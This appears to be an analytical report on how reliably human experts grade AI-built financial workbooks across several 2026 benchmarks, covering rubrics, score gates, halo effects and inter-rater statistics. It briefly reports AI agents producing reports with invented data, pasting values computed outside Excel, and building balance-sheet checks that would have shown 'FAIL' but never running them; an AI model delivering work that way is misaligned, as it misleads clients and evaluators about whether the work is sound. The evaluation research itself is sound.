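Construction can affect criteria worth 38% of the points, although many of these also reward correct figures. Suppose a submission has perfect slides and a workbook with perfect figures but no working formulas. The gate that Krumdick and colleagues describe in their main text would reject it, but the one printed with this rubric doesn't mention formulas. If graders applied only the printed gate, the submission would lose roughly 260 to 390 points, depending on how strictly they read the levels and whether they also deducted for a hardcoded debt schedule. It would still score about 60% to 70%, compared with GPT-5.4's average of 70.9% across the audit.

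The reported correlation limits how often graders can have disagreed on that scale. The lead expert's scores and the graders' were estimated earlier to have rarely departed from their usual difference by more than 6.7 percentage points, or about 63 points on the buyout rubric. Graders who often disagreed about whether a workbook had formulas at all would have exceeded that limit, unless other disagreements offset these. But if one grader gave a workbook all 30 points for auditability and another gave it none, their totals would differ by only 3.2 percentage points.

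### Equal totals from opposite faults

Here are two invented scorecards for one buyout workbook, using levels from the real rubric.

| Criterion | Maximum | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Company overview in the slides | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Link to interest expense | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Auditability | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| Valuation multiples | 15 | 10 | 15 |
| All other criteria | 775 | 560 | 560 |
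| Total | 940 | 675 | 675 |

Both graders give the workbook 71.8% because their differences, which add up to 100 points across five criteria, cancel exactly. Grader A thinks the research is excellent but found interest typed in as a fixed value and calculations that are slow to check. Grader B thinks the model is sound but found a badly labelled source and a thin account of the company.

A manager using A's scorecard would have someone rebuild the interest calculation before anybody changed an assumption, while a manager using B's would have someone fix a label and write a better slide. Averaging the two scorecards doesn't help, because the average describes a workbook with slightly weak research and slightly weak construction, which neither grader saw.

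Cancelling affects the correlation when it happens across many workbooks. Suppose the difference between the two graders' scores has a standard deviation of 5 points for research and 5 points for construction. If the two differences are unrelated, their sum has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. If they correlate at −0.8, so that a grader who is harsher on one category is usually more generous on the other, the standard deviation of the sum falls to about 3.2 points. The graders' totals are then less than half as far apart, even though they disagree just as much about each category.

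Totals could agree even when judgements of construction differ if graders decide early that a workbook deserves about 70% and then adjust the scores on individual criteria until they add up to it. Only the individual scorecards could show whether this happened in FrontierFinance.

### The halo effect

Graders can also agree on every category without having judged the categories separately. In the halo effect, an overall impression influences the score for each quality. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that the scores officers gave soldiers for different qualities were too closely related to be independent assessments.

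A grader's overall impression of a spreadsheet might come from a tidy summary page. Suppose this impression accounts for 80% of the variance in the grader's scores on every criterion, and two graders' impressions correlate at 0.9. Their scores on each criterion will then correlate at about 0.72, even if neither grader looked at a formula before scoring auditability. This agreement would look respectable, but it would mostly show that the graders liked the same workbooks.

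A reader who has the scorecards can check for this. If grader A's data scores predict grader B's construction scores as well as A's construction scores do, the construction scores contain little agreement specific to construction.

Krumdick and colleagues told their annotators to evaluate each workbook "holistically". That makes sense for a financial model, where a mistake on one sheet can cause errors on another. But it could also encourage graders to rely on their general opinion of the workbook when scoring the criteria that take longest to check.

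*Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (Asthana, Saksena and Sahu, 2026) shows how closely scores on different criteria can rise and fall together, even when an expert has tried to keep the criteria separate. The benchmark tested three AI agents that read documents and write reports. Former consultants scored 210 responses from 0 to 3 on data integrity, analytical rigour, relevance, execution precision and format. A consultant with more than 15 years' experience had merged a longer list into these five criteria before scoring began, so that they wouldn't overlap.

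The criteria still overlapped, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaging 0.60. Asthana and colleagues concluded that the rubric probably measures two or three underlying qualities. Their published correlations are also consistent with just one, since a single common dimension accounts for about 68% of the variation in the five scores.

The experts' scores for data integrity and execution precision had the highest correlation of any two criteria, at 0.74, and their scores for data integrity and format had the lowest, at 0.45. The lower correlation is reassuring, because an agent can format invented figures well.

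The overlap could have causes other than a halo effect. An agent that reads the wrong file will probably also calculate the wrong answer, and a capable agent may do well on everything. The average of the five scores also had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of task-specific yes-or-no checks that a response passed, so at least some of the overlap probably reflects real quality. Because one expert gave all five scores for a response, the study can't separate that quality from the expert's general impression. A second expert reviewed the scores and could correct them, but didn't score the responses from scratch, so the study doesn't measure agreement between graders.

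Overlapping criteria also make totals agree better than their parts. Suppose two graders used five criteria with equal spreads, and each grader's scores for different criteria correlated at 0.60, as in this benchmark. If the two graders' scores correlated at 0.60 on the same criterion and 0.55 on different ones, the full formula gives a correlation between their totals of (5 × 0.60 + 20 × 0.55)/(5 + 20 × 0.60), or 0.82. Pairings of different criteria contribute 11 of the 14 units in the numerator, so the agreement on totals here is mostly agreement about which responses were good in general.

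### Agreement by dimension in a drug discovery study

Agreement can look very different when it is reported separately for each category. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026) studied an AI assistant that chemists at the drug company AstraZeneca use to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five researchers in AI for chemistry judged 30 of its answers on four dimensions: completeness, relevance of content, clarity of structure, and whether the assistant had stayed within its intended role.

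Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 for completeness but only 0.12 to 0.27 for the other three dimensions. When Granqvist and colleagues pooled all the judgements, kappa was 0.54, whereas the average of the four separate values is about 0.3.

Pooling the dimensions raised the figure because it counted differences between them as agreement. Suppose two graders each mark 90% of answers as relevant and 10% as complete, choosing the answers independently at random. On each dimension they give the same mark 82% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is zero for both. In the pooled list, half of all marks are positive, so the agreement expected by chance falls to 50%. Kappa rises to 0.64, although the graders agree only that answers are more often relevant than complete.

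The experts probably agreed best on completeness because they could compare each answer with notes on what it should include. The notes were less help in judging whether the assistant had stayed within its role. Of the 30 answers, one expert marked 1 as falling short of that role and another marked 13. Granqvist and colleagues attributed the disagreement to different readings of the rubric and treated this dimension as the least reliable of the four.

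Some of the disagreement came from experts being inconsistent with themselves. The experts each saw five answers twice, without being asked to compare them, and gave the same label 82% of the time. Five repeated answers are too few to measure this consistency well for any one dimension. Among FrontierFinance's graders, the gap in agreement between data retrieval and construction may have been as wide as it was among these experts, or much narrower.

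### High totals for unusable workbooks

Graders could agree on every criterion and still give unusable work a high total. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) introduced MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks in which an agent must build a financial model from a workbook of instructions, assumptions and questions. An agent that returned the workbook unchanged would generally score around 50%, because many of the 129 criteria concern structure and format, and the original file already meets a lot of them.

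So an agent can score 50% on this benchmark without doing anything. High scores are also misleading. One version of Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1, but no agent passed more than 16% of the tasks under the benchmark's stricter pass rule.

One of the failures was on a task that called for a daily model of a company's finances over ten years and answers to 130 questions about the results. Fable 5.1, working in Anthropic's Claude Cowork product, was the only agent to answer every question correctly. But it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon, and its financial model broke when Poeltl and colleagues tested it with very different inputs. A client who wanted to start the forecast a year later would have needed someone to edit the model by hand.

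GAUGE, the benchmark from Lu and colleagues, includes a case in which the numbers themselves were wrong. DeepSeek v4-flash built a financial model of the phone company Verizon that passed 96% of the criteria that applied to it, but the balance sheet didn't balance in any of the five forecast years. A company's assets must equal its debts and other liabilities plus the owners' share, so the forecast was impossible. The agent had built a sheet of checks that would have shown "FAIL" five times, but it never ran them.

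Adding up the criteria would have given this workbook 60 out of 100. On GAUGE's scale, a workbook gets 60 if it meets every requirement at a professional standard without excelling at any.

### Gates and what they cost

A gate stops good marks elsewhere from making up for a fault like this. GAUGE has eight, and computer code decides whether a workbook fails each one. A failed gate sets a maximum score, and the lowest maximum applies if a workbook fails several:

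$$\text{final score} = \min(\text{average over criteria},\ \text{lowest maximum from a failed gate})$$

| Fault | Maximum score |
|---|---|
| The forecast uses information from after the task's cut-off date | 35 |
| The balance sheet does not balance | 40 |
| The cash flow statement does not match the balance sheet | 45 |
| Typed-in values fill more than 10% of the forecast cells | 50 |
| An assumption cites a cell that is empty or does not exist | 50 |
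| The parts of the business do not add up to the whole | 55 |
| A circular calculation does not resolve | 60 |
| The step from company value to value per share is missing or wrong | 60 |

The Verizon model therefore scored 40 instead of 60. Across the benchmark, the gates changed the order of only 11 of the 276 pairs of agents. In 10 of those 11, the agent that failed gates more often had ranked higher under simple addition.

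Good work can also fail a gate. Senior analysts averaged 88.3 points and Claude Fable 5 averaged 53.4, yet the analysts failed at least one gate in 17% of their attempts, compared with 10% for Fable 5. Lu and colleagues explain that the gates partly measure whether a workbook follows the required format exactly, which software does more consistently than people. They had wanted a set of 12 professional research models to pass every gate, but found that such models contain broken links to data services and assumptions that are legitimately typed in. They kept the gates strict and tested them on models in the required format instead.

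A badly written gate does more damage than a badly written criterion. The first version of GAUGE's citation gate required every number in an accompanying memo to appear in a separate file of assumptions. This rule failed 77% of the agents' results, mostly because memos contain many numbers that aren't assumptions, such as rounded results. Lu and colleagues narrowed the gate and rescored everything.

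The consulting benchmark has a harsher gate, which sets the whole score to zero if an expert gives a zero on any of the five criteria. Its effect depends on how an agent fails:

| Agent | Average score without the gate | Average score with the gate | Responses with a zero, out of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.2 | 52.6 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.2 | 38.5 | 29 |

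The gate barely lowered o3's score because o3's seven failures had zeros on all five criteria and already scored very low. Claude's failures were often partial, such as a well-organised report containing invented data, so the gate doubled the gap between the two models. Such a penalty may be right for invented data, but it also lets one expert's choice between 0 and 1 on a single criterion decide an entire score.

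MBABench-2.0 allows for such errors. To pass, a workbook must have the right final answers, but it can fail a few of the other criteria: one of the most important and two or three at each lower level. Poeltl and colleagues needed this tolerance because the LLM judge that checks 109 of the criteria wrongly reports a fault about 1.8% of the time. If a single reported fault failed a workbook, a perfect one would pass only about 14% of the time. With the tolerance, it passes 94.6% of the time. The tolerance also lets some workbooks with real faults pass, and the judge misses about 11% of the faults it should catch. Many agents pass no tasks, so Poeltl and colleagues also report the ordinary score, because the pass rate can't be used to compare those agents.

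A gate on auditability would be harder to apply than one on whether a balance sheet balances, because it would depend on the judgements FrontierFinance's graders disagreed on most. Under the current buyout rubric, if two graders give the same workbook 0 and 5 points for auditability and agree on everything else, their totals differ by about half a percentage point. Suppose the rubric instead capped a workbook at 50% if it got zero for auditability. For a workbook that would otherwise score 72%, their totals would then differ by about 22 percentage points.

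## Why do competent graders disagree about whether work can be checked and maintained?

A grader judging whether work can be checked and maintained has to search for hidden faults and predict what other people will need to do with the work. Two careful graders may disagree because they search different cells or imagine different users. Sometimes one of them has missed something, but other disagreements are differences of professional opinion, and researchers dispute how to handle those.

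### What the two qualities mean in a workbook

To check a number, a reviewer needs to see how the workbook calculated it, so the cell needs a live formula rather than a pasted value. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to simulate trading over more than 1,000 rows. It calculated the results outside Excel and pasted them into the output columns. The numbers were correct, but a reviewer could not trace them, and they would not have updated if someone had changed an input.

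A live formula can also be hard to check if it does too much. Suppose a company pays 6.5% interest on debt of $200 million and earns 2% on cash of $40 million. A single formula can return the net cost of $12.2 million. If the modeller uses three cells instead, the reviewer sees $13 million of interest paid, $0.8 million of interest earned and the difference between them. A formula that wrongly added the two amounts would return $13.8 million. That total looks just as plausible on its own, but the mistake is obvious next to the two amounts.

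Maintaining a workbook means changing it without breaking it. One criterion in MBABench-2.0, the later version of the same benchmark, is that a single labelled date drives every period in the workbook. If a takeover slips by three months, an analyst changes that date and the whole timeline moves. Poeltl and colleagues explain that without this single date, the analyst has to find and update every cell that depends on the date, and may miss some.

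Features that make work easier to check often make it easier to maintain, but they can also conflict with each other. Splitting a formula into steps makes it easier to follow but adds rows, and a workbook with thousands of extra rows is harder to navigate. MBABench-2.0 suggests splitting formulas that nest more than about three functions, but allows longer formulas where splitting would bloat the workbook. Graders who accept this rule can still disagree about how many extra rows are too many.

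These qualities matter because other people use the workbook after its author has finished. Yen and colleagues describe how a financial model goes from the analyst to managers and vice-presidents, and then to the client's staff, many of whom test different assumptions. Misreading a workbook can be expensive. When Barclays bought assets of the failed bank Lehman Brothers in 2008, it acquired 179 more assets than it intended. Poeltl and colleagues attribute the mistake to an unclear spreadsheet.

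### A correct workbook with a fixed timeline

DayMonthYear is the MBABench-2.0 task, described earlier, on which Claude Fable 5.1 answered all 130 questions correctly but typed in the dates and the ten-year horizon. The agent has to forecast a company's accounts for each of 3,653 days and value the company. Poeltl and colleagues estimate that this would take a person about nine hours.

The calendar affects nearly every figure. A cost of $100 a day comes to $3,100 in January and $2,800 in February. Some costs fall only on weekdays, so the cost per weekday is seven-fifths of the daily average. Other events happen on exact dates, such as a payment to the owners every 12 April.

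The questions could not reveal the fixed dates, because they all concerned the period in the instructions.

Eleven of the 14 agents that did not use the research team's own software built DayMonthYear workbooks whose periods could only be changed manually.

Fable 5.1's workbook failed two of MBABench-2.0's 12 most important criteria, one on flexible time periods and one on handling extreme but plausible inputs. The benchmark allows only one such failure, so the workbook did not pass. Under the published weights, though, the two failures together would lower its score by only about five or six points out of 100.

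The seriousness of the fault depends on how the client will use the workbook. The typed-in dates do no harm if the client wants one valuation on one date and will never open the file again, but they make the workbook close to useless if the client plans to update the forecast every quarter. A grader who doesn't know the client's plans has to guess.

### Faults that show only on inspection

A typed-in number looks the same on screen as a calculated one until somebody clicks on the cell. Suppose a workbook has 2,000 forecast cells and 20 of them contain typed-in values. A grader who checks 50 cells at random has about a 60% chance of finding none of them. If two graders each check their own 50 cells, the chance that one finds a typed-in value and the other doesn't is 48%. They would then give different scores even though they were equally careful and had the same standards. If each checked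 300 cells, the chance would fall to about 7%.

Real graders don't check cells at random, and experienced ones know where to look. But some faults are hard to see even when a grader looks in the right place. In one workbook that Yen and colleagues studied, an agent added up the wrong four quarters of earnings and still got the expected answer, because the quarterly figures were similar.

Another such fault is a wrongly anchored reference. It points to the right cell in the original formula but to the wrong one when somebody copies the formula elsewhere. Yen and colleagues planted this error in two workbooks to test their LLM judge, and the judge missed it in both.

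A workbook's own checks can also mislead a grader. In one MBABench-2.0 workbook, a summary cell displayed "OK" unless a check returned "FAIL". If a check broke and returned an error instead, the summary still displayed "OK". Poeltl and colleagues found the same flaw in dozens of workbooks. A grader who trusts the summary will give a higher score than one who opens the checks.

People who compare workbooks quickly seem to overlook hidden faults. For *SpreadsheetArena*, Kundurthy, Na and colleagues (2026) collected 4,357 votes from people comparing pairs of AI-built workbooks without knowing which model had made each one. Workbooks with more text and more coloured cells were more likely to win. The share of formulas with numbers typed into them had no detectable effect on the result, even for finance tasks.

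The finance professionals in the same study often disagreed with the voters. They rated both workbooks in 52 of these contests and gave the two the same overall score in 13. In the other 39, they preferred the voters' choice 22 times (56%), little better than chance.

### Different users, conventions and experience

Even when graders find the same features, they may value them differently. MBABench-2.0 assesses whether a workbook's structure suits its use, because a model for a single deal and a model for continuous planning need different amounts of detail and flexibility. Switches for five scenarios help a planning team but may only slow down a manager who has an hour to check one valuation.

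SpreadsheetArena's votes also suggest that preferences depend on what the workbook is for. Number formatting, such as currency signs or fixed decimals, made a workbook more likely to win on finance tasks but less likely to win on academic ones. Kundurthy and colleagues suggest that researchers may prefer raw values at full precision. But they tested 29 features in each of five categories, so a few such results would probably appear by chance.

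Conventions also differ between firms. Public guides to financial modelling agree on principles but, as Poeltl and colleagues note, leave open whether to show costs as negative numbers. Either choice works if everybody knows which one applies. But if a reviewer from another firm adds a $100 cost with the wrong sign, the forecast profit will be off by $200. That reviewer may reasonably call the workbook hard to maintain, while its author's colleagues find it clear.

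Published rubrics differ in similar ways. In Excel, an author can give a cell a name, such as "TaxRate", and use the name in formulas. The GAUGE benchmark gives top marks for consistent references only if the cells with the main results are named. MBABench-2.0's guidelines reserve names for a few inputs that the whole workbook uses, because too many names hide where the numbers come from. A workbook that names its main results could therefore gain credit on GAUGE and lose it on MBABench-2.0.

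Graders' experience also affects what they look for. Someone who has had to extend a colleague's forecast by a year knows to check for typed-in dates, but a grader who has mainly compared finished models with a template may look first at labels and layout. FrontierFinance's annotators had mostly built templates, which may be one reason they disagreed with the lead expert about construction.

GAUGE gives some indirect evidence that skill in constructing financial models depends on experience. Lu and colleagues had 55 people build models. Finance students met 65.7% of the criteria on mechanical construction, junior analysts 85.8% and senior analysts 92.5%. People who often make construction mistakes in their own work are probably less likely to notice them in someone else's, although the study didn't test the participants as graders.

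### How much finance professionals disagree

SpreadsheetArena has the most direct evidence on agreement about AI-built workbooks. Five people from investment banking and private equity, each with at least two years of financial modelling experience, rated 104 workbooks from 1 to 5 on six dimensions. To measure agreement, Kundurthy and colleagues had three of the five rate each of 15 workbooks. One person rated each of the other 89.

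They used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here *D<sub>o</sub>* is the average disagreement between scores for the same workbook, and *D<sub>e</sub>* is the average disagreement between scores picked at random from all the workbooks. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree no better than chance.

Alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.51 across the six dimensions, so disagreement about a single workbook was 49% to 73% of what random pairing would produce. If the scores on a dimension had a standard deviation of one point, two experts would typically differ by 1.0 to 1.2 points. One point separates "acceptable" from "below average", which the rating scale describes as needing substantial work to fix.

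The raters had a written description of each level. On the dimension that covers typed-in values, a workbook got 2 for "many" of them, 3 for "occasional" ones and 4 for "rare" ones, but the instructions didn't say how many cells each word meant. Vague wording can't be the only problem, though. None of the six dimensions had an alpha above 0.51, not even the one that covered formula errors and wrong calculations, which should be largely a matter of fact.

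Fifteen workbooks are too few to measure alpha precisely, and alpha, like r, falls when scores vary little. Low variation probably reduced alpha for colour and formatting, where 78% of ratings were 1 or 2. Kundurthy and colleagues give only the range of the six alpha values, so it isn't clear whether the experts agreed less about structure than about errors.

### Analysts who build differently but grade alike

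GAUGE seems at first to show even greater disagreement. Lu and colleagues collected 137 professional workbooks covering 65 companies. Two or three analysts had independently modelled each company, so each workbook could serve as an answer key for the others on the same company. A workbook's score was the share of up to nine quantities that fell within a set tolerance of the key, such as 5% for revenue and 10% for value per share.

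The median score was 0.33. In 92.6% of the 108 comparisons that had enough data, it was below 0.70. The analysts agreed best on quantities they could look up and worst on those they had to judge:

| Quantity | Share of comparisons within the standard tolerance | Share within three times that tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate on a risk-free investment | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | 47% | 60% |
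| Tax rate | 32% | 66% |
| Long-run growth after the forecast | 27% | 47% |
| Value per share | 24% | 53% |
| Discount rate for future cash | 13% | 56% |

Some of the analysts worked from different years' accounts, but the result held when Lu and colleagues compared only workbooks based on the same year. The median was still 0.33, and none of the 14 comparisons of value per share came within 10%.

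In this experiment, two analysts' discount rates for the same company typically differed by about 1.5 percentage points. A reviewer who opens someone else's model will therefore often want to change the discount rate. Maintainability matters because the valuation needs to update when they do. The experiment compared the numbers that analysts chose, so it does not show how much they disagree about how to build a model.

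The same researchers also report that three experts independently scored 460 cases against a written rubric, using a three-level scale. The experts agreed with one another 89.4% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.85, which is much better agreement than in SpreadsheetArena.

The two GAUGE results are compatible because building a model and grading one are different tasks. Two analysts might choose discount rates of 8% and 9.5%, yet agree that both models calculate the rate consistently with the company's debt. The rubric covers that consistency and doesn't require a particular rate.

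GAUGE's written descriptions may also have helped. For sources, a workbook gets the middle score if its less obvious assumptions have a source or a label marking them as assumptions, and the top score if every key assumption has a precise reference and a one-line reason. Graders can check these conditions by looking at particular cells, which is easier than deciding whether typed-in values are "occasional" or "rare".

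The 89.4% is weak evidence about construction because it covers only the 23 criteria that need judgement, and most of these concern forecasts, valuation and the written memo. Code checks whether forecast cells contain formulas. Lu and colleagues also received only summary statistics from the expert audit, so they could not examine the individual disagreements.

### The same problem in software

Programmers have studied maintainability longer than financial modellers have, and they disagree about it too. In *Defining a Software Maintainability Dataset* (2020), Schnappinger, Fietzke and Pretschner had 70 professionals rate code from nine Java projects. The raters disagreed significantly in 17% of cases. They cared most about whether they could understand the code, which depends partly on what the reader already knows. The researchers combined the ratings to estimate the most probable true label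 for each piece of code, which treats disagreement as random error around a correct answer.

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether maintainers of open-source projects would accept code that passes their tests. It gave an agent 18 real tasks from such projects. The agent's code passed the tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of its work was ready to merge. Common problems were poor test coverage, formatting and general code quality.

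METR's 2026 study of SWE-bench also measured how consistent the maintainers were. They reviewed human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, without knowing where the changes came from, and approved only about two-thirds of them. This may be partly because standards had changed since the original decisions and reviewers couldn't ask the author questions. But if maintainers reject a third of the changes that their own projects once accepted, a single rejection is weak evidence that a change is bad. METR allowed for this inconsistency and still concluded that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

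### Error or legitimate difference

MBABench-2.0 tries to remove disagreement by making the criteria exact. Every agent receives "house standards" like a firm's internal guidelines. They specify that costs are negative, zeros appear as dashes and the font is Arial 10. They also require the agent to build for later use whenever it is foreseeable. Each criterion is then either satisfied or violated. Poeltl and colleagues argue that this is fairer to agents, which no longer lose marks for conventions they couldn't have known, and that it makes scores easier to compare.

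This approach leaves out the view of anyone outside the imaginary firm. Graders will mark violations in a workbook that perfectly follows another bank's conventions, even though that bank's staff could easily check and maintain it. The standards let an author depart from them and note the reason, but someone still has to decide whether the reason is good. Exact wording also works better for fonts than for the most important questions, and graders must still judge whether a structure suits its purpose and whether later use was foreseeable. Poeltl and colleagues checked their LLM judge against experts, but that doesn't show whether two experts would apply these standards the same way.

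In GAUGE, Lu and colleagues try to record how much professionals differ. For the discount rate, they give full marks to any value within a range based on professional models and partial credit to values just outside it, so an agent doesn't lose marks merely because it disagrees with one analyst.

A range wide enough to include most professionals will also include some bad answers. Lu and colleagues set ranges by industry and tested them on held-out professional values. The ranges included 80.8% of these values, but also about a third of the false values they created by shifting the real ones by twice the typical disagreement between analysts. A range also reflects what professionals usually do, which may not be what they should do. If most analysts typed in their dates, a range based on practice would treat typed-in dates as normal.

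For construction, Lu and colleagues' GAUGE requires at least 95% of forecast cells to contain formulas, although they found that professional research models typically reach only 92% to 94%. Both benchmarks treat a forecast of pasted values as a fault, and GAUGE allows for differences mainly in the numbers that analysts have to judge, so the two disagree less than their methods suggest.

Neither approach fully suits verifiability and maintainability, because a single score for either often mixes a fact with an opinion. Whether Fable 5.1 typed the dates into its DayMonthYear workbook is a fact, and a grader who misses it has made an error that more time or better software would correct. How many points the workbook should lose for it is an opinion that depends on what the client will do next year. If one grader gives the workbook 25 out of 30 and another gives it 10, the first may have overlooked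 the typed dates, or seen them and decided they didn't matter. The average, 17.5, wouldn't show which happened.

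## Does agreement with a lead expert show that the scores are right?

Agreement with a lead expert shows that the graders score work much as that one expert does. For the scores to be right, the expert must also be right, and the rubric must cover what makes the work usable. The 0.965 correlation between FrontierFinance's graders and its lead expert doesn't establish either, because they all used the same rubric and may have missed the same faults.

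### What each correlation tests

If a bank treats GPT-5.4's average score of 70.9% as a measure of how usable the agent's financial models are, it makes three assumptions. The correlations are relevant to only two of them.

| Assumption | Evidence from agreement | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The graders apply the rubric alike | 0.986 among the primary graders | All the graders misread a criterion in the same way |
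| The graders apply the rubric as the lead expert does | 0.965 with the lead expert | The expert makes the same mistake as the graders |
| The rubric and the expert capture what a bank needs | None | A fault costs the client money but costs the workbook no points |

The way Krumdick and colleagues wrote the benchmark provides some evidence for the last assumption. A finance professional designed the rubrics, and a former investment banker helped develop the tasks. These are good reasons to expect the rubrics to cover most of what a bank cares about, but more agreement between graders would not strengthen that expectation.

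The lead expert may also have written the rubrics. If so, the correlation of 0.965 would show that the graders understood the rubrics as their author intended, but not that another banker would have written similar ones.

### A shared taste for polished work

Graders can agree almost perfectly and still be wrong in the same way. In this invented example, each grader's score for a workbook has three unrelated parts:

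$$\text{score} = \text{true quality} + \text{shared taste for polish} + \text{individual noise}$$

True quality accounts for 60% of the variance in the scores, the shared taste for 38.6% and individual noise for 1.4%. Two graders share everything except the noise, so their scores correlate at 0.60 + 0.386, or 0.986. The correlation between a grader's scores and true quality is their covariance, 0.60, divided by the product of their standard deviations, 1 and √0.60, which gives √0.60, or only 0.77.

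If the scores have a standard deviation of 13 points, as FrontierFinance's AI scores do, the graders' shared taste for polish contributes a standard deviation of about 8 points. If two workbooks were equally good, but one was a standard deviation more polished than average and the other a standard deviation less, every grader would score the more polished one about 16 points higher. That gap is larger than GPT-5.4's average lead of 9.1 points over Opus 4.6.

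Hiring more graders would hardly help. Averaging over a very large panel removes the noise in the graders' scores but not their shared taste, so the correlation with true quality would rise only from 0.775 to 0.780.

A lead expert can expose the graders' shared taste for polish only if the expert doesn't share it. An expert who likes polish as much as the graders do, and is equally consistent, would also correlate with them at 0.986. An expert who scored true quality without error would correlate with them at 0.77, and the team would know something was wrong.

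FrontierFinance's correlation of 0.965 is therefore reassuring if the expert was a sound judge and scored the workbooks separately. If the expert made no errors, the graders' shared taste could account for at most 5.5% of the variance in their scores, or about 3 points. But if the expert had the same taste, the correlation would not limit how much that taste could have affected the scores.

### Why the graders agreed less with the expert than with one another

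Noise in the graders' scores would keep their correlation with the expert below 1 even if they and the expert were judging exactly the same thing. With a correlation of 0.986 among graders, the highest expected correlation between one grader and a noise-free expert is √0.986, or about 0.993. The reported correlation with the expert is lower, for at least three possible reasons.

The expert's own scores may have been noisy. If the expert was judging the same thing as the graders, an expert reliability of about 0.944 would produce a correlation of 0.965. The noise in the expert's scores would then have a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, compared with 1.5 for a grader. That much noise is plausible for a senior person with less time for each workbook. Krumdick and colleagues don't report whether the expert scored any workbook twice, so outsiders can't estimate the noise.

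Or the graders may have shared a view that the expert did not. The same analyst guided them, and as template builders they may all have been more lenient than the expert toward a workbook that looked orderly but was hard to change.

The pattern of disagreement fits this explanation somewhat better. Random lapses by the expert should affect every category, but the disagreements were mostly about construction. Still, construction is harder to judge, so everyone's scores for it, including the expert's, are probably noisier.

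Chance could also explain the gap. The correlations come from at most 20 workbooks, and at that sample size the confidence interval for 0.965 includes 0.986.

If the expert's scores were noisy, the graders' scores may be better. But if the graders shared a blind spot about construction, the expert's scores are better, and averaging the scores of two or three annotators would not have corrected the error.

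### How an audit can produce agreement

Training is supposed to make graders agree. Without it, one grader might deduct points for a balance sheet that balances only because of a made-up figure, while another accepts it. Once the supervisor tells everyone how to treat such figures, the scores will be closer, and they will be just as close if the supervisor is wrong. High agreement after training therefore shows that the graders learned the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is right.

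Checking finished scorecards, as FrontierFinance's lead expert may have done, can raise agreement even more. If an expert's independent scores would correlate with the graders' at 0.80, but the expert sees the graders' marks first and moves 60% of the way towards them, the correlation rises to 0.97. Even a careful expert might do this, because a mark already written down looks reasonable unless there is a clear objection to it.

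Paying graders to agree can have a similar effect. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied 211 students who wrote essays on blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing, some with access to AI. The graders had master's degrees or doctorates, though not necessarily in those subjects. Each earned $15 and could win another $10 in a lottery, with better odds if their scores were similar to other graders' scores.

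The bonus discourages careless marking, since a grader who hasn't read the essay will find it hard to predict the other graders' scores. It also discourages graders from using specialist knowledge. A biologist might spot a serious mistake about gene editing and think the essay deserves 4 out of 10 for accuracy. If the other graders are likely to miss the mistake and give it 7, the biologist is more likely to get the bonus by giving it 7 too.

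Before grading, the graders also read two sample essays with suggested scores and reasons. Contractor and Reyes gave the same material to their AI grader, Claude Fable 5.1, so that it would apply the same standards as the human graders. If a suggested score was too high because the essay was fluent, the human graders and the AI could both have learned to overrate fluent writing.

However, the experiment also used a multiple-choice test, where a marker's taste can't affect the scores as it can with essays. Students with access to AI also scored 7.2 percentage points higher on this test, which they took without AI.

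More recently, some audits have used AI to draft the judgements and an expert to approve them. *Fidelity Probes for Specification-Code Alignment* (Erata, Zhou and Huan, 2026) describes a system that checks whether a written specification matches a program. For each question about what the program does, the system compares an answer taken from the code with one taken from the specification. One expert audited 120 of these questions, using documents that already contained AI-drafted judgements.

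| What the expert judged | Judgements | AI drafts the expert changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the answer taken from the code was correct | 120 | 0 |
| Whether the system's verdict on the first specification was correct | 120 | 25 |
| Whether its verdict on the final specification was correct | 120 | 7 |

The 25 changes show that the expert did not simply approve everything. But the expert's finding that 119 of the 120 answers from the code were correct matches the AI's draft. An expert working without the draft might have reached the same figure or a lower one. Erata and colleagues are open about this and call the method "AI-assisted human adjudication".

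Experts agreed much less when they worked individually on another task. Five specialists reviewed 24 mismatches the system had reported between a program and its documents. On the 18 that all five felt able to decide, Fleiss' kappa was 0.13. They agreed well about data and business rules but disagreed about navigation and screen behaviour, which a new version of the program might not need to preserve.

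Reported mismatches are harder to judge than ordinary questions, so the missing drafts can't account for all of that disagreement. Reviewers can also still agree with earlier verdicts they haven't seen. In another check, a reviewer who couldn't see the software's decisions judged whether pairs of questions and answers had the same meaning, and agreed with the software on 51 of 53.

### Fifty-three readers and 300 essays

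The choice of graders can matter more than how carefully they work. The best-known demonstration is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, a 1961 study by Paul Diederich, John French and Sydell Carlton of the Educational Testing Service (ETS). They asked 53 people to sort 300 essays by college students into nine grades. The readers included teachers of English and other subjects, writers, editors, lawyers and business executives. They had no rubric, so they used their own ideas of good writing.

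About a third of the essays received all nine grades, and no essay received fewer than five different ones. On average, two readers' grades correlated at 0.31.

The disagreement was systematic. Diederich and colleagues found five groups of readers who graded alike. One group cared most about ideas, and the others about organisation, wording, mechanics such as spelling, or personal style. An audit that recruited only readers who cared about spelling would have found much better agreement, but it might have given low grades to the essays with the best ideas.

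Averaging the grades wouldn't have settled which group was right. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the average of all 53 readers' grades would have had a reliability of about 0.96, but it would have combined five opinions about good writing, with weights that depended on whom the researchers happened to invite.

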